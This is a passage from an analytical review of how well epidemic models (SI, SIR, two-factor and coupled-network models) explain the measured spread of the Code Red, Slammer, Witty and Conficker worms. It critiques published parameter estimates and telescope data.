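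CAIDA also recorded the time of the last scan it received from each infected host. Zou and colleagues read its graph as showing that more than 150,000 hosts fell silent before midnight. Owners had patched or rebooted some, and network operators had filtered the traffic of others. But CAIDA counted a host as silent from its last recorded scan, so a machine that the monitors detected only occasionally could seem to have stopped long before it did. Moore and colleagues add that most hosts stopped in the final hour, and some of these may have stopped early because their clocks ran fast. The figure of 150,000 therefore probably overstates how many machines people had patched, rebooted or filtered.

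### The two-factor model

In the SI model the number of infected machines can never fall, but the hourly scan counts declined during the last few hours of 19 July. Zou and colleagues attributed the decline to people protecting their machines and to the worm's traffic slowing it down.

Their model divides the vulnerable population into four groups. Let s be the share still susceptible, i the share infected and scanning, h the share infected earlier but since patched or cut off, and v the share protected before the worm reached them. The share ever infected is j = i + h. Then

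ds/dt = −β s i − μ s j

di/dt = β s i − γ i

dh/dt = γ i

dv/dt = μ s j

β = β₀ (1 − i)^η

The terms β s i and γ i are the infection and removal terms of the SIR model. The new term, μ s j, is the rate at which people patch machines, filter their traffic or disconnect them before they catch the worm. This rate rises with j, because more people hear of the worm as infections accumulate, and falls as fewer unprotected machines remain. Zou and colleagues thought that this process would itself resemble an epidemic, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a slow end.

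In the last equation, the infection rate β falls as more machines scan. Router manufacturers had reported that the flood of packets to random addresses filled the memory of some smaller routers and forced them to restart. The exponent η sets the size of this effect. With η = 3, β drops to 73% of its initial value when a tenth of the machines are infectious and to 22% when four tenths are. Setting η and μ to zero gives the SIR model, and setting γ to zero as well gives SI.

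Zou and colleagues assumed a population of one million machines, with one infected at the start, and chose β₀ = 0.8, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06 and η = 3. The first three are rates per unit of model time, which they then matched to clock time. With these values, the number of infectious machines peaks and then declines. At the peak, about 39% of machines are infectious, 19% have been infected and removed, 14% were protected before they could be infected, and 28% are still vulnerable. The curve for infectious machines follows the hourly number of sources recorded by Eichman and a second observer, including the late decline.

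### Nearly everyone, or 60%?

At 19:00 UTC, the fitted SI curve is at 99.6% of its maximum. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had found most of the servers it would ever find. Zou and colleagues calculated that only about 60% of the susceptible machines online had been infected by then. If Zou and colleagues were right, patching and congestion had protected a large part of the internet, and many machines were still vulnerable when the worm stopped.

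The two-factor model's better fit does not establish that the model is right, because it contains the SI model as a special case and so cannot fit worse with well-chosen parameters. Zou and colleagues picked the parameters by hand to match the same data they used to judge the model, and they had no separate measurement of how quickly people patched or how much the worm's scanning slowed.

The assumed population is also a weak point. Zou and colleagues started from a survey that found about six million IIS servers, and assumed that fewer than two million were online on 19 July. With a million vulnerable machines, their model gives about 580,000 infections by the peak, but CAIDA had counted only 359,104 by midnight. If CAIDA's figure were 60% of the total, the population would have been about 600,000. Zou and colleagues used 360,000 in their 2003 simulation, which would mean that the worm had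 infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

The scan curve could not have revealed the error, because the population and the scan rate affect its height and growth rate only through their product.

Kolesnichenko, Haverkort and colleagues (2016), in *Fitting a Code-Red Virus Spread Model*, tried to estimate the vulnerable population with a formal fitting method. They fitted a model with patching to CAIDA's data, leaving out everything after about 16:20 UTC. Assuming six million vulnerable machines and correcting for scans that predated the outbreak, they obtained a relative squared error of 1.6%. They then tried 60 populations between 500,000 and six million, and the error fell to 0.2% with two million. Both fits are close, though one population is three times the other, and even the smaller is more than five times CAIDA's count. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether their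 parameters are the correct ones.

The worm's code provides better evidence on this point. If each machine tried at least 4.7 addresses a second, a K of 1.6 to 1.8 implies fewer than about 405,000 to 455,000 vulnerable machines. CAIDA's 359,104 would then be roughly 80% to 90% of them. The estimate assumes that most connection attempts left the infected machine's network, and a lower effective scan rate would raise the limit. Still, it suggests that by midnight the worm was much closer to saturation than a population of one million would imply.

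Eichman's counts also show little sign of the congestion effect. The number of sources rose by 69% between the hours beginning at 16:00 and 19:00 UTC. In the two-factor model, a rise of that size leading up to the peak halves the infection rate. If each machine had been scanning much more slowly, scans per source should have fallen, but they rose from 4.3 to 4.5. This is weak evidence, because a machine that slows down enough disappears from both counts.

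A third cause of the late decline may have been people switching off their office PCs for the night. Moore and colleagues found that during the August outbreak, the number of active infected machines rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. They inferred that many were office PCs whose users did not know they were running a web server. About 44% of the July victims were in the United States, where offices on the East Coast were closing at about 21:00 UTC. The two-factor model may therefore treat some machines as patched or cut off when they were only switched off overnight.

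Zou and colleagues were therefore right that the SI model leaves out something important about the last hours of the outbreak. But patching, filtering, congestion, switched-off PCs and weaker monitoring can all flatten the curve, and the July counts are not detailed enough to measure the effect of each.

### What the August ratio measured

Machines with inaccurate clocks kept the worm alive after 19 July, and it began spreading widely again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues found a K of about 0.7 for this second outbreak, compared with 1.8 in July. Because the code was the same, they assumed that each infected machine scanned at the same rate as before. On that assumption, K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so that number must have fallen to 39% of its July level. They concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half the systems in the 11 days between the outbreaks.

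This method is attractive because it requires only the ratio of two growth rates, not N or r. But the answer depends on the July estimate. Roessler used 1.6 instead of 1.8 and calculated that July had 2.3 times as many vulnerable machines as August, so August had 44% as many as July. The method also assumes that the worm's scans reached the same parts of the internet both times, and that a similar share of the vulnerable machines was switched on while the worm was growing.

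A survey by Moore and colleagues can be used to check the conclusion about patching. Every day from 24 July, they probed 10,000 randomly chosen machines from those infected in July to see whether they had been patched. The patched share grew by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. It was 32% when the worm returned and rose to 64% only afterwards. Patching alone would have lowered K from 1.8 to about 1.2, so something else must account for the rest of the drop to 0.7. Many addresses in the survey refused the connection or did not answer. Some administrators had probably switched off IIS, and some internet providers had blocked web traffic to their customers. The drop in K is therefore better evidence that fewer vulnerable machines were reachable than that machines had been patched.

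Even that fall may have been smaller than the ratio suggests. CAIDA recorded about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77% of its July count. Some machines may have appeared under more than one address that day, but this would have to have been common to explain the gap between 77% and 39%.

Staniford (2001), in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, reports that he could estimate the worm's growth rate, K, from early August data before there was any sign of saturation, and from it predict roughly when the worm would level off and how many machines it would infect relative to July. The worm did level off that day. He could attempt this forecast only because the same worm had already gone through a full outbreak in July. His estimate of relative size came from comparing the two outbreaks and assumed that the scan rate had not changed.

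### Reboots and monthly returns

Code Red existed only in a machine's memory, so a reboot removed it but left the machine vulnerable. Some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. In the SI model, each vulnerable machine receives an average of *Ka* successful probes per hour, where *a* is the infected share of vulnerable machines. Near saturation in July this rate was about 1.8, so a rebooted machine would typically have stayed uninfected for little more than half an hour. Even if owners had rebooted a tenth of the infected machines every hour, the endemic level in the SIS model would have been 1 − 0.1/1.8, or 94% of vulnerable machines.

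Reboots could therefore be common without noticeably lowering the curve, and they don't show up in CAIDA's running total because a reinfected machine normally kept its address. In the two-factor model, however, a machine that stops scanning never resumes.

The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its code switched on the 20th of each month to flooding a White House web address with traffic. After the 28th it did nothing until the next month. Analysts learned this by reading the code, and none of the models could have predicted it. Moore and Shannon believed that the worm would have infected more machines if it had kept spreading, though at a falling rate.

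The worm returned every month and, according to Staniford and colleagues, grew stronger each time. The SI model cannot produce this pattern with a fixed population. The researchers suggested that people kept adding vulnerable machines, because Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, but they considered the question open.

Infected machines are also harder to count in a long outbreak. Between 2 and 16 August, CAIDA saw two million addresses sending the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Much of the difference came from machines whose providers had given them new addresses. A logistic curve fitted to the running total of addresses would have greatly overestimated the number of machines.

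### Code Red II

On 4 August a different worm began to exploit the same flaw. Its code contained the name "CodeRedII", but it had nothing else in common with the original. Code Red II mostly targeted nearby addresses. It picked an address from the infected machine's own block of 65,536 with probability 3/8, from the surrounding block of 16.8 million with probability 1/2, and from the whole internet with probability 1/8.

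Code Red II broke the assumption of homogeneous mixing because it favoured nearby addresses. Suppose 360,000 machines are vulnerable worldwide and 100 of them share one block of 65,536 addresses. A uniformly random probe finds a vulnerable machine about once in 12,000 tries. A Code Red II probe from inside the block finds one of the 100 about once in 1,750 tries, until most of them are infected and the local probes are largely wasted. The worm's speed therefore depends on how vulnerable machines cluster in the address space. Staniford and colleagues considered this kind of spread significantly harder to model. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, thought that multiplying the infection rate by a constant would be enough. That may work for the average speed of an outbreak, but it cannot show clusters filling up at different times.

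Local scanning also made the worm hard to measure. CAIDA's telescope contained no vulnerable machines, so no infected machine had an address close enough to scan it preferentially. Code Red II ran several times as many threads as its predecessor but sent only an eighth of its probes to the internet at large. Moore and colleagues saw no change in total traffic when it appeared, and they could not tell the two worms apart without recording the contents of the packets. A monitor near a cluster of infected machines would have received far more scans than average.

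Moore and colleagues report that Code Red II also stayed dormant on a newly infected machine for a day, then restarted it before beginning to spread. In a second message to the same mailing list, Roessler (2001) examined a Dutch site's record of the original Code Red, which was losing machines to Code Red II. During most of 4 August the decline followed an upside-down logistic curve, as he expected if Code Red II was taking over the machines logistically. Then the decline suddenly became exponential, which the model could not reproduce. He thought the forced restarts were the most likely cause. A model of Code Red II would need to track when each machine was infected, but the SI equation uses only the current number of infected machines.

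## Slammer, 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that Microsoft had already patched. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It contained no code meant to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, and some airlines cancelled flights and cash machines stopped working. The SI model matched the start of the outbreak very well, but it stopped fitting when infected machines ran out of bandwidth, while many vulnerable machines were still uninfected.

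### A worm in one packet

Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and used UDP, a protocol that lets a machine send data without opening a connection first. An infected machine could therefore send copies to random addresses as fast as its internet link allowed, whereas Code Red's threads spent most of their time waiting for replies to their connection attempts.

In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, Weaver, Staniford and colleagues calculated that a machine uploading at one megabit per second could try 280 addresses a second, and one uploading at 100 megabits per second could try 28,000. Code Red tried about six a second. The fastest Slammer machine that Moore and colleagues observed directly tried 26,000 addresses a second, and they estimated an average of about 4,000 during the worm's early growth.

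Mistakes in Slammer's random number generator confined each copy to a subset of addresses. The copies started from different seeds, so together they still covered the internet fairly evenly, and researchers could estimate the total number of scans by monitoring small blocks of addresses. But many copies never tried a monitored address, so the researchers treat the 74,856 infected addresses they recorded in the first 30 minutes as a lower bound. They also could not determine when each machine was infected.

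### The growth rate and the doubling time

Moore and colleagues fitted an SI curve to scan reports from DShield, a project that pools firewall logs from volunteers. The curve fitted extremely well until the scan rate abruptly levelled out. According to Weaver and colleagues, classic growth lasted for about the first 40 seconds.

With r = 4,000 scans a second and N = 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula K = rN/2^32 gives a K of about 0.07 per second, or 4.2 new infections per infected machine per minute. This predicts that the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2/K = 9.9 seconds.

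*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, an earlier report by the same researchers, Moore, Paxson and colleagues, estimates from several datasets that each infected machine initially caused 7 (±1) infections a minute. It equates this with a doubling time of 8.5 (±1) seconds, but the two figures do not agree. At a rate K of 7 infections a minute, one machine takes 1/K, or 8.6 seconds, on average to infect another. Newly infected machines also spread the worm during that time, so the number of infected machines grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 8.6 seconds and doubles in ln 2/K, or 5.9 seconds.

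| Starting point | Infections per machine per minute (K) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Scan rate and number of vulnerable machines | 4.2 | 9.9 seconds |
| Reported doubling time, if correct | 4.9 | 8.5 seconds |
| Reported infection rate, if correct | 7.0 | 5.9 seconds |

The infection rate is probably the correct figure, because the same report seems to contain the same error for Code Red. It gives that worm a doubling time of about 37 minutes. Moore's group had fitted a K of 1.6 per hour to Code Red, which implies a doubling time, (ln 2)/K, of 26 minutes. The report's figure is close to 1/K, which is 37.5 minutes.

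The slip does not affect the comparison between the two worms, since both doubling times are too long by the same factor of 1.44, but it matters greatly when the doubling time is used in a model. In one minute of unchecked growth, an outbreak grows 130-fold if it doubles every 8.5 seconds and 1,100-fold if it doubles every 5.9 seconds. It is therefore safer to recalculate the doubling time from a paper's value of K.

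If the true K was 7 per minute, the predicted value is only 60% of that. Part of the gap may come from the population figure, since 75,000 is a lower bound. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) puts the number of machines Slammer infected between 75,000 and 100,000, and the higher figure would raise the prediction to 5.6 per minute. The average scan rate is also uncertain, because the monitors could not count the infected machines during the first minutes. As with Code Red, the mechanism predicts the growth rate to within a factor of about two.

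### Why the scans levelled off

Slammer's total scanning rate peaked at just over 55 million scans a second in under three minutes. At the early rate of 4,000 scans a second per machine, fewer than 14,000 machines could have produced that peak, and 75,000 machines would have produced 300 million scans a second.

The main reason is that infected machines shared internet connections. If an office has several database servers behind one connection, the first infected server may fill that connection by itself. When a second server is infected, the two compete for the same bandwidth, and the office sends out no more scans than before. Some networks also shut down under the load.

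The cause of the levelling is much clearer for Slammer than for Code Red. Network operators began to filter Slammer's traffic within an hour, but the scans had levelled off within minutes. The two-factor model's falling infection rate could reproduce the levelling, but the model does not represent the network links.

The plateau was probably real, although Wei and Mirkovic (2008), in *Correcting Congestion-Based Error in Network Telescope's Observations of Worm Dynamics*, suggest that it came from the measuring equipment. They point to a graph from the University of Wisconsin's telescope that peaks at 80 million scans a second for the whole internet. If the telescope covered 1/256 of all addresses, it was receiving one gigabit per second, the speed of a common type of link. But the 2003 papers describe monitored networks of about 65,000 addresses each, and a network of that size would have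 received only about 840 packets a second at the peak, or under three megabits per second. Moore and colleagues also found the same total in every dataset whose coverage they knew. One reason for doubt is that the Wisconsin record has a gap that begins 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, close to the peak.

Once the total number of scans stops growing, the SI equation no longer applies. Let S be the constant total per second. Each vulnerable machine then receives S/2^32 scans a second, however many others carry the worm, so the infected share a follows

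da/dt = (S/2^32)(1 − a)

The factor a drops out of the right-hand side because new victims no longer add scans. With S at 55 million, the number of machines still uninfected halves every 54 seconds and falls by 90% in three minutes. This fits the estimate that the worm reached most of its victims within ten minutes. It also means that infections kept rising after the scans levelled off, so it would have been wrong to read the plateau as the end of the outbreak, as Staniford's group had done with Code Red.

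### Models with shared links

In *Preliminary Results Using Scale-Down to Explore Worm Dynamics* (2004), Weaver, Hamadeh, Kesidis and Paxson tried to reproduce the fall in scans per infected machine, which in their data went from over 19,000 a second to about 800. They first simulated an internet of equal clusters, each with 18 vulnerable machines behind one link, and then one with clusters of unequal size.

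George Kesidis also expressed the idea as a set of equations, which Kesidis (2005), in *PSU worm modeling and emulation project*, calls coupled Kermack-McKendrick equations, after the authors of the original SIR model. Suppose there are M networks with n vulnerable machines each. The model assumes that a single infected machine fills its network's link, which carries σ scans a second, and that the core of the internet never slows the traffic. It ignores infections within a network. Let y_j be the number of networks with j infected machines, and Y the number with at least one. The total number of scans is then σY per second, and

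dy_0/dt = −(σY/2^32) n y_0

dy_j/dt = (σY/2^32) [(n − j + 1) y_(j−1) − (n − j) y_j], for j from 1 to n

The first equation counts clean networks that receive their first infection. In the second, networks enter state j when one more machine catches the worm and leave it when the next one does. Adding up the equations for all infected networks gives

dY/dt = (σn/2^32) Y (M − Y)

This is the logistic equation again, but for networks instead of machines. The SI model therefore still describes the scans, as long as the modeller treats each network as a single host.

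Kesidis set σ to 15,000 and n to 18. With 73,784 vulnerable machines, this gives 4,099 networks of 18 machines each. The scan rate per infected machine starts at 15,000 a second and falls to 15,000/18, or 833. The total scan rate levels off at 61 million a second, close to the measured peak.

In the same equations, scanning can approach its maximum while most machines are still uninfected. A network is clean only if none of its 18 machines is infected, so when a share x of machines is infected, a share (1 − x)^18 of networks is clean. When 99% of networks are sending scans at full speed, only 23% of machines are infected.

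*A model of the spread of randomly scanning Internet worms that saturate access links* (2008) reports that these equations represent Slammer's total scan rate accurately. The scan rate per infected machine is harder to match. If all networks are the same size, most early infections land in uninfected networks, so the average stays high at first and is still 74% of its starting value when half the networks are infected. Real networks differ in size, and the worm tends to find large ones early. Further infections there soon have to share a link, which lowers the average sooner. Kesidis reports that a version with several classes of network, based on internet routing data, matched both rates accurately.

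Some of this agreement follows from how Kesidis chose the parameters. He took σ from the initial number of scans per machine and n from the ratio of the initial to the final number, so the two ends of that curve had to match. The initial number also conflicts with the measured growth. If 73,784 machines were vulnerable and each infected one scanned 15,000 addresses a second, K would be 0.26 per second and the outbreak would double every 2.7 seconds, more than twice as fast as the measured rate implies.

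A likely explanation is that the early data undercounted infected machines. If a machine tried 4,000 addresses a second, its first packet would have taken 16 seconds on average to reach a monitor with 65,536 addresses, by which time the number of infected machines would have grown almost sevenfold. Dividing all the scans by the few machines already detected makes each machine look much faster than it was. Shared links certainly reduced the scans per machine, since 55 million scans divided among 75,000 machines is about 730 each. But the drop from 19,000 may overstate the effect.

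Wei, Mirkovic and Swany (2005) took a more detailed approach in *Distributed Worm Simulation with a Realistic Internet Model*, simulating the links themselves and following each scan across the large networks that make up the internet. When ordinary traffic z and worm traffic w together exceed a link's capacity B, each scan gets through with probability B/(z + w). The simulator can represent congestion in the middle of the internet, which Kesidis's equations leave out. But little data on link capacities existed, so Wei and colleagues sorted networks into three sizes and inferred a typical capacity for each pairing of sizes, which added more assumptions than a close match to one scan curve could confirm.

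### What shrinking a simulation changes

Simulating millions of scans a second takes a lot of computing power, so Weaver, Hamadeh and their co-authors simulated a smaller internet. If a modeller divides both the number of vulnerable machines and the number of addresses by 100, a random scan is as likely to find a victim as before, and K stays the same. They found that the method worked, but the simulated worm spread too early and results varied more from run to run, as they do in any small population.

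The first side effect comes from the starting point. A simulation must start with at least one infected machine, and one machine out of 750 is a hundred times the share that one out of 75,000 is. The small outbreak therefore skips the time the real one needs to grow a hundredfold, which is ln(100)/K, or about 40 seconds if K is 7 per minute. This error is large because the real outbreak reached its full scan rate in under three minutes.

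Differences in scanning speed between machines matter most in the same early period. Chen and Chen (2016), in *Characterising heterogeneity in vulnerable hosts on worm propagation*, showed that a worm spreads more slowly on average when its hosts scan at different rates than when they all scan at the mean rate. Suppose half the machines make one scan per second and half make three. If the first infected machine is slow, the average wait for the next infection is three times as long as if it is fast. Averaged over both cases, the wait is a third longer than if every machine made two scans per second.

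Differences in scan rate average out once the worm has infected a few dozen machines. In a scaled-down simulation with 5,000 vulnerable machines and 65,536 addresses, the worm infected all of them in 28 seconds when every machine made ten scans a second. It took 55 seconds when some machines made one scan a second and others made 91, with the same mean. Nearly all the extra time came before 1% of the machines were infected, and after that the curves had the same shape. Because this delay depends on the first few infections, it does not shrink with the network, so it takes up a larger share of a small simulated outbreak than of a full-sized one.

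### Witty as a second case

Researchers could test these ideas again on the Witty worm of March 2004. It too fitted into one packet and sent copies as fast as each machine's connection allowed. It attacked firewall and intrusion detection software made by Internet Security Systems, and infected about 12,000 machines in 45 minutes. Unlike Slammer, it gradually destroyed its hosts by overwriting parts of their disks. Shannon and Moore found that half of the infected machines were no longer sending detectable traffic after 12 hours, partly because people had filtered the traffic and cleaned machines.

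The mechanism again gives roughly the right speed. At the height of the outbreak, infected machines sent an average of 970 packets a second. With 12,000 vulnerable machines, that makes K 0.0027 per second, and growth from 160 infected machines to 90% of the total should take about 40 minutes. But the prediction depends heavily on when the average was measured. Over a longer period, it was only 357 packets a second, which would increase the predicted time to almost two hours.

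A mistake in Witty's code provided a better test, which didn't require a scan rate. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, reconstructed the worm's random number generator and found that it never produced 10% of all addresses and produced another 10% twice as often as the rest. After 1,000 seconds, the worm had infected about a third of the machines at ordinary addresses that it would infect in the first 75 minutes. Since two thirds of those machines had escaped so far, machines with twice the exposure should have escaped with probability (2/3)², so 56% of them should have been infected, and about half were.

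Kumar and colleagues also found evidence that infected machines shared links. Of the machines that lost most of their packets on the way to the telescope, 20% were the only infected machine in their block of 65,536 addresses, compared with 50% of machines with smaller losses.

Li, Hamadeh and colleagues, in *Emulating sequential scanning worms on the DETER testbed*, added the removal of infected machines to Kesidis's equations and applied them to Witty. They assumed 3,000 networks with four vulnerable machines each, tried several removal rates, and chose the one that fitted best. The simulated outbreak closely followed the real number of active machines but peaked slightly higher. The fit shows that the equations can describe Witty, but not that they could have predicted it, because the cluster size was a guess and the removal rate was tuned to the same data. The real outbreak was ahead of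 the simulated one at first because the simulation began with a single infected machine.

For Witty, the telescope did distort the scan curve. The recorded traffic levelled off after about 800 seconds, when it filled the telescope's 100-megabit link in California. Scaling up the recorded packets gives a maximum of three million scans a second for the whole internet. Wei and Mirkovic estimated how many packets were missing by tracking machines that had appeared before the congestion began, and put the maximum at ten million. In a model fitted to the uncorrected curve, the link's limit would have appeared as a property of the worm.

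The telescope detected 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds of the outbreak, far more than random scanning from one machine could plausibly find if each victim had a single address. Kumar and colleagues traced these machines to one US military installation and found that twelve of them had addresses the worm's generator could never produce. They concluded that the attacker had started with a list of known targets.

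Errata Security (2014), a security company, disputed this on its blog. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspected all the traffic to a large range of addresses, and a packet to any of them could infect the sensor. A sensor that watched 65,536 addresses was 65,536 times as exposed as an ordinary machine. On this account, the curve combines an outbreak among sensors, which took seconds, with a much slower one among ordinary machines.

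The company supported its case with leftover memory contents. Infected machines attached this data to the packets they sent, and the machines they infected passed part of it on. If the attacker had started with a list of a hundred targets, there should have been about a hundred versions of the inherited data. There were only two, so the attacker had apparently infected just two machines directly.

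Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected the idea of such sensors, because many of the early victims started scanning before the worm had sent any packet to their block of addresses. Errata Security replies that the army's sensors watched traffic at other bases but were managed from one block of addresses. This answers the objection, but the company did not know how many sensors there were or which address ranges they watched.

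Both accounts contradict the assumption of homogeneous mixing, since in one some machines were chosen in advance and in the other some were far more exposed than the rest. Li and colleagues found that starting their simulation with more infected machines brought its curve closer to the real one. That change would improve the fit under either account, so the improvement doesn't show which is correct.

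## Conficker and the counting of botnets

Conficker began to spread on 21 November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. An updated version released at the end of December could also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. One group of researchers modelled the worm's first day as an epidemic with three routes of infection. Another modelled the next six years with a curve that assumes nothing about how the worm spread. Both groups had to work with records of internet addresses, which are a poor measure of how many machines were infected.

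### Three routes

CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* describes how an infected machine scanned random addresses, addresses on its own local network, and addresses close to machines it had already infected. Nolan (2009), in *Conficker/Downadup Scanning*, quotes a Symantec analyst who found that the worm repeated these scans in an endless loop. Code Red II had also favoured addresses near the infected machine, but Conficker could search near its earlier victims too, even those on another continent.

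Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2014), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, gave each route its own share of the worm's effort, w, and its own infection rate, β. They simplified the third route to the ten subnets next to the scanning machine, where a subnet is a block of 256 addresses. In each ten-minute step, a susceptible address escapes infection with probability

P = (1 − w_g β_g)^I × (1 − w_l β_l)^(I/M) × (1 − w_n β_n)^(4.3 I/M)

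The subscripts stand for global, local and neighbouring. I is the number of infected addresses and M the number of subnets with at least one vulnerable address, so I/M is the average number infected per such subnet. On average, 4.3 of a subnet's ten neighbours contained vulnerable addresses. In each step, a share 1 − P of the susceptible addresses becomes infected and a share γ of the infected ones recovers permanently, as in the SIR model.

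The data came from CAIDA's telescope on the day of the outbreak. Zhang and colleagues treated an address as infected from its first probe and as recovered after its last probe of the day. They found 430,135 infected addresses in 92,267 subnets, or 4.7 per subnet. They classified the route of each new infection as local if the same subnet already contained an infected address, neighbouring if only a neighbouring subnet did, and global otherwise.

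| Route | Share of new infections | Inferred share of scanning | Inferred infection rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 16% | 89.1% | 0.000000077 |
| Local | 61% | 5.3% | 0.32 |
| Neighbouring | 23% | 5.6% | 0.032 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated that an infected machine made 82.5 probes per step and assumed that this number was the same on every route. They obtained each of the three infection rates by dividing it by the number of addresses within reach, which is 256 for local scanning, 2,560 for neighbouring subnets and 2^30 for global scanning. The global number is 2^30 because a bug limited the worm's random scans to a quarter of the internet. The high local rate of 0.32 is 82.5/256, so it doesn't depend on how similar the computers in a subnet are, although Zhang and colleagues explain it by that similarity. The similarity is reflected instead in the clustering of vulnerable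 addresses.

### A fit to a known outbreak

Zhang and colleagues started their model at 04:00 UTC with 423,899 susceptible, 3,945 infected and 2,291 recovered addresses. These add up to 430,135, the number of addresses the telescope had identified as infected by the end of the day. The susceptible pool therefore consisted of the addresses that would send their first probe later that day. Nobody could have known its size at 04:00, when only 1.4% of the addresses had been infected.

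The researchers also averaged the parameters over 04:00 to 16:00, the same period the curves reproduce. They call the curves predictions, and the curves match the data closely, but they were fitted to a completed outbreak. A forecast would have needed an independent estimate of the vulnerable population and parameters from before 04:00.

The match also doesn't test the mixture of routes, because any mixture with the same combined infection rate would produce the same curve. All three exponents in the formula are multiples of I, so P is a single constant raised to the power I, and the model is an ordinary SIR model with one combined infection rate. With the inferred values, each infected address initially causes about 0.145 new infections per step, which gives an R0 of 2.3. The formula gives an R0 above 20 for a worm that scans only locally, although such a worm could never leave the subnets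 where it started. When Zhang and colleagues compared different mixtures, they avoided this problem by simulating the subnets individually.

The 89.1% therefore depends on the rule that assigned infections to routes, which favours local spread. Under this rule, an infection caused by a random probe from another country counted as local if the machine's neighbour was already infected. CAIDA could check for random scanning without relying on neighbours, because the bug limited random scans to a quarter of all addresses. Between 01:30 and 05:00 UTC, more than 70% of the newly scanning addresses belonged to that quarter, and CAIDA concluded that random scanning was probably the main route at that stage. The figure then slowly declined. This finding covers only the beginning of the outbreak, so it does not refute a global share of 16% for the whole day, but it is a reason to doubt that the rule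 sorted the early infections correctly.

The inferred probing rate of 82.5 probes per step, or about eight a minute, is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues interpret this low rate as a deliberate attempt to avoid detection. But CAIDA published a packet log from an infected machine it considered typical, which tried 12 telescope addresses in 67 seconds. The telescope received about one in 256 random probes, so the machine was making roughly 45 probes a second, more than 300 times the inferred rate. One machine may be unrepresentative, but a likely reason for the gap is that the model calculates the probing rate from successful infections and assumes that every probe to a vulnerable address succeeds. If firewalls blocked most of these probes, the true rate would be much higher.

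### Could one route have been enough?

The main conclusion of *Hybrid Epidemics* is that Conficker needed to mix scanning methods, because no single method would have caused a large, fast outbreak. In the simulations, local scanning alone failed to start an outbreak, and neighbouring scans alone spread the worm very slowly. A mixture of 40% global, 20% local and 40% neighbouring scans did better than Conficker's actual mixture.

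Zhang and colleagues argue that the infection rate from global scanning, 0.000000077 per step, was many orders of magnitude below the recovery rate of 0.064. This comparison is misleading because the first figure is the chance of infecting one particular address, and more than 400,000 were vulnerable. A machine making 82.5 random probes per step would have found a vulnerable address about once in 2,500 probes, causing 0.033 infections per step. Over an average infection of 156 minutes, this gives an R0 of about 0.5, half of what global scanning alone would have needed to sustain the outbreak.

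That margin depends on the 156 minutes, which is far too short for a real recovery. At that rate, a machine would have about a one in 10,000 chance of still being infected a day later. Yet CAIDA's hourly count of scanning addresses stayed high after the outbreak and reached 145,586 on 1 December, compared with a maximum of 114,911 on the first day. Many of the "recovered" machines had presumably been switched off, moved to a new address, or not sent another probe to the telescope. If infections lasted more than about five hours on average, the same calculation would put R0 above 1 for global scanning alone.

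### Machines switched off at night

Dagon, Zou and Lee (2006), in *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, had already built a model in which machines go offline while still infected. They studied about 50 botnets by redirecting the domain names that infected machines used to contact their controllers, so that the machines connected to the researchers' server, known as a sinkhole. The traffic from each region rose and fell every day, probably because people turned off their computers at night.

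Let α(t) be the share of machines online at time t. Within one time zone, with s and i as the susceptible and infected shares, the model is

di/dt = β α² s i − γ α i

The infection term contains α twice because the attacking machine and its target must both be on. If half the machines are off, new infections fall to a quarter of the rate when all are on. Removal contains α once, since people usually clean a machine while it is running. In the model of the whole internet, each region has its own α and receives infections from all the others.

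Dagon and colleagues tested the model on a botnet of 350,000 machines that spread by random scanning. It matched the number of infected European machines online much better than an SIR model did. This was an easy comparison, because they had derived α from the botnet's own traffic and the SIR model has no daily rhythm. In a harder test, they fitted the model to one botnet and used it to predict two others that exploited the same flaw. The predictions worked well for Europe and less well for North America and Asia. The predictions covered only the timing of the rise and fall, because the researchers had scaled the curves to the same height. All three botnets also dated from the same three weeks.

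The time of release matters most for a worm that takes several hours to spread. A very fast worm infects whatever is online within the hour, and a slow one spreads over several days and nights whenever it is released. Dagon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red with its victims divided equally between the three regions. It infected the most machines in six hours when released at around 12:00 UTC, which is evening in Asia, midday in Europe and morning in North America. A worm released at midnight UTC had infected more machines than one released at 06:00 for the first several hours after release, but then fell behind.

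Conficker took about 15 hours to reach its first-day peak, so daily cycles should have affected it. CAIDA saw a consistent daily rhythm in the following weeks that peaked at about 14:00 UTC. But Zhang and colleagues report that daily cycles had only a marginal impact on their results, and they do not describe how they tested this.

The two findings may be compatible. Zhang and colleagues give switching off a computer as an example of recovery, so their recovery rate already includes part of the daily cycle. They also fitted only 12 hours of data, and a machine switched off for the night looks the same as a cleaned one until it starts scanning again the next morning. Their result shows that a model of the first day does not need a separate daily cycle, but it provides little evidence of how much the cycle affected the worm. The time-zone model could not have settled that question either, because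 Dagon and colleagues did not design it for malware that combines several ways of spreading.

### Addresses and machines

Researchers who measure Conficker by counting IP addresses count a machine again whenever its provider gives it a new address, as with Code Red. Shared addresses cause the opposite error, since all the computers in an office or home may appear as one.

Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, let researchers measure both errors that come from counting addresses instead of machines. They took control of it for ten days in early 2009. Each infected machine sent an identifier, calculated mainly from its hard disk, that stayed the same when its address changed. The researchers counted about 182,800 machines but 1,247,642 addresses, almost seven times as many. One machine used 694 addresses. Counting addresses can also give too low a total, as in one group where 9,336 infected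 machines shared 2,753 addresses.

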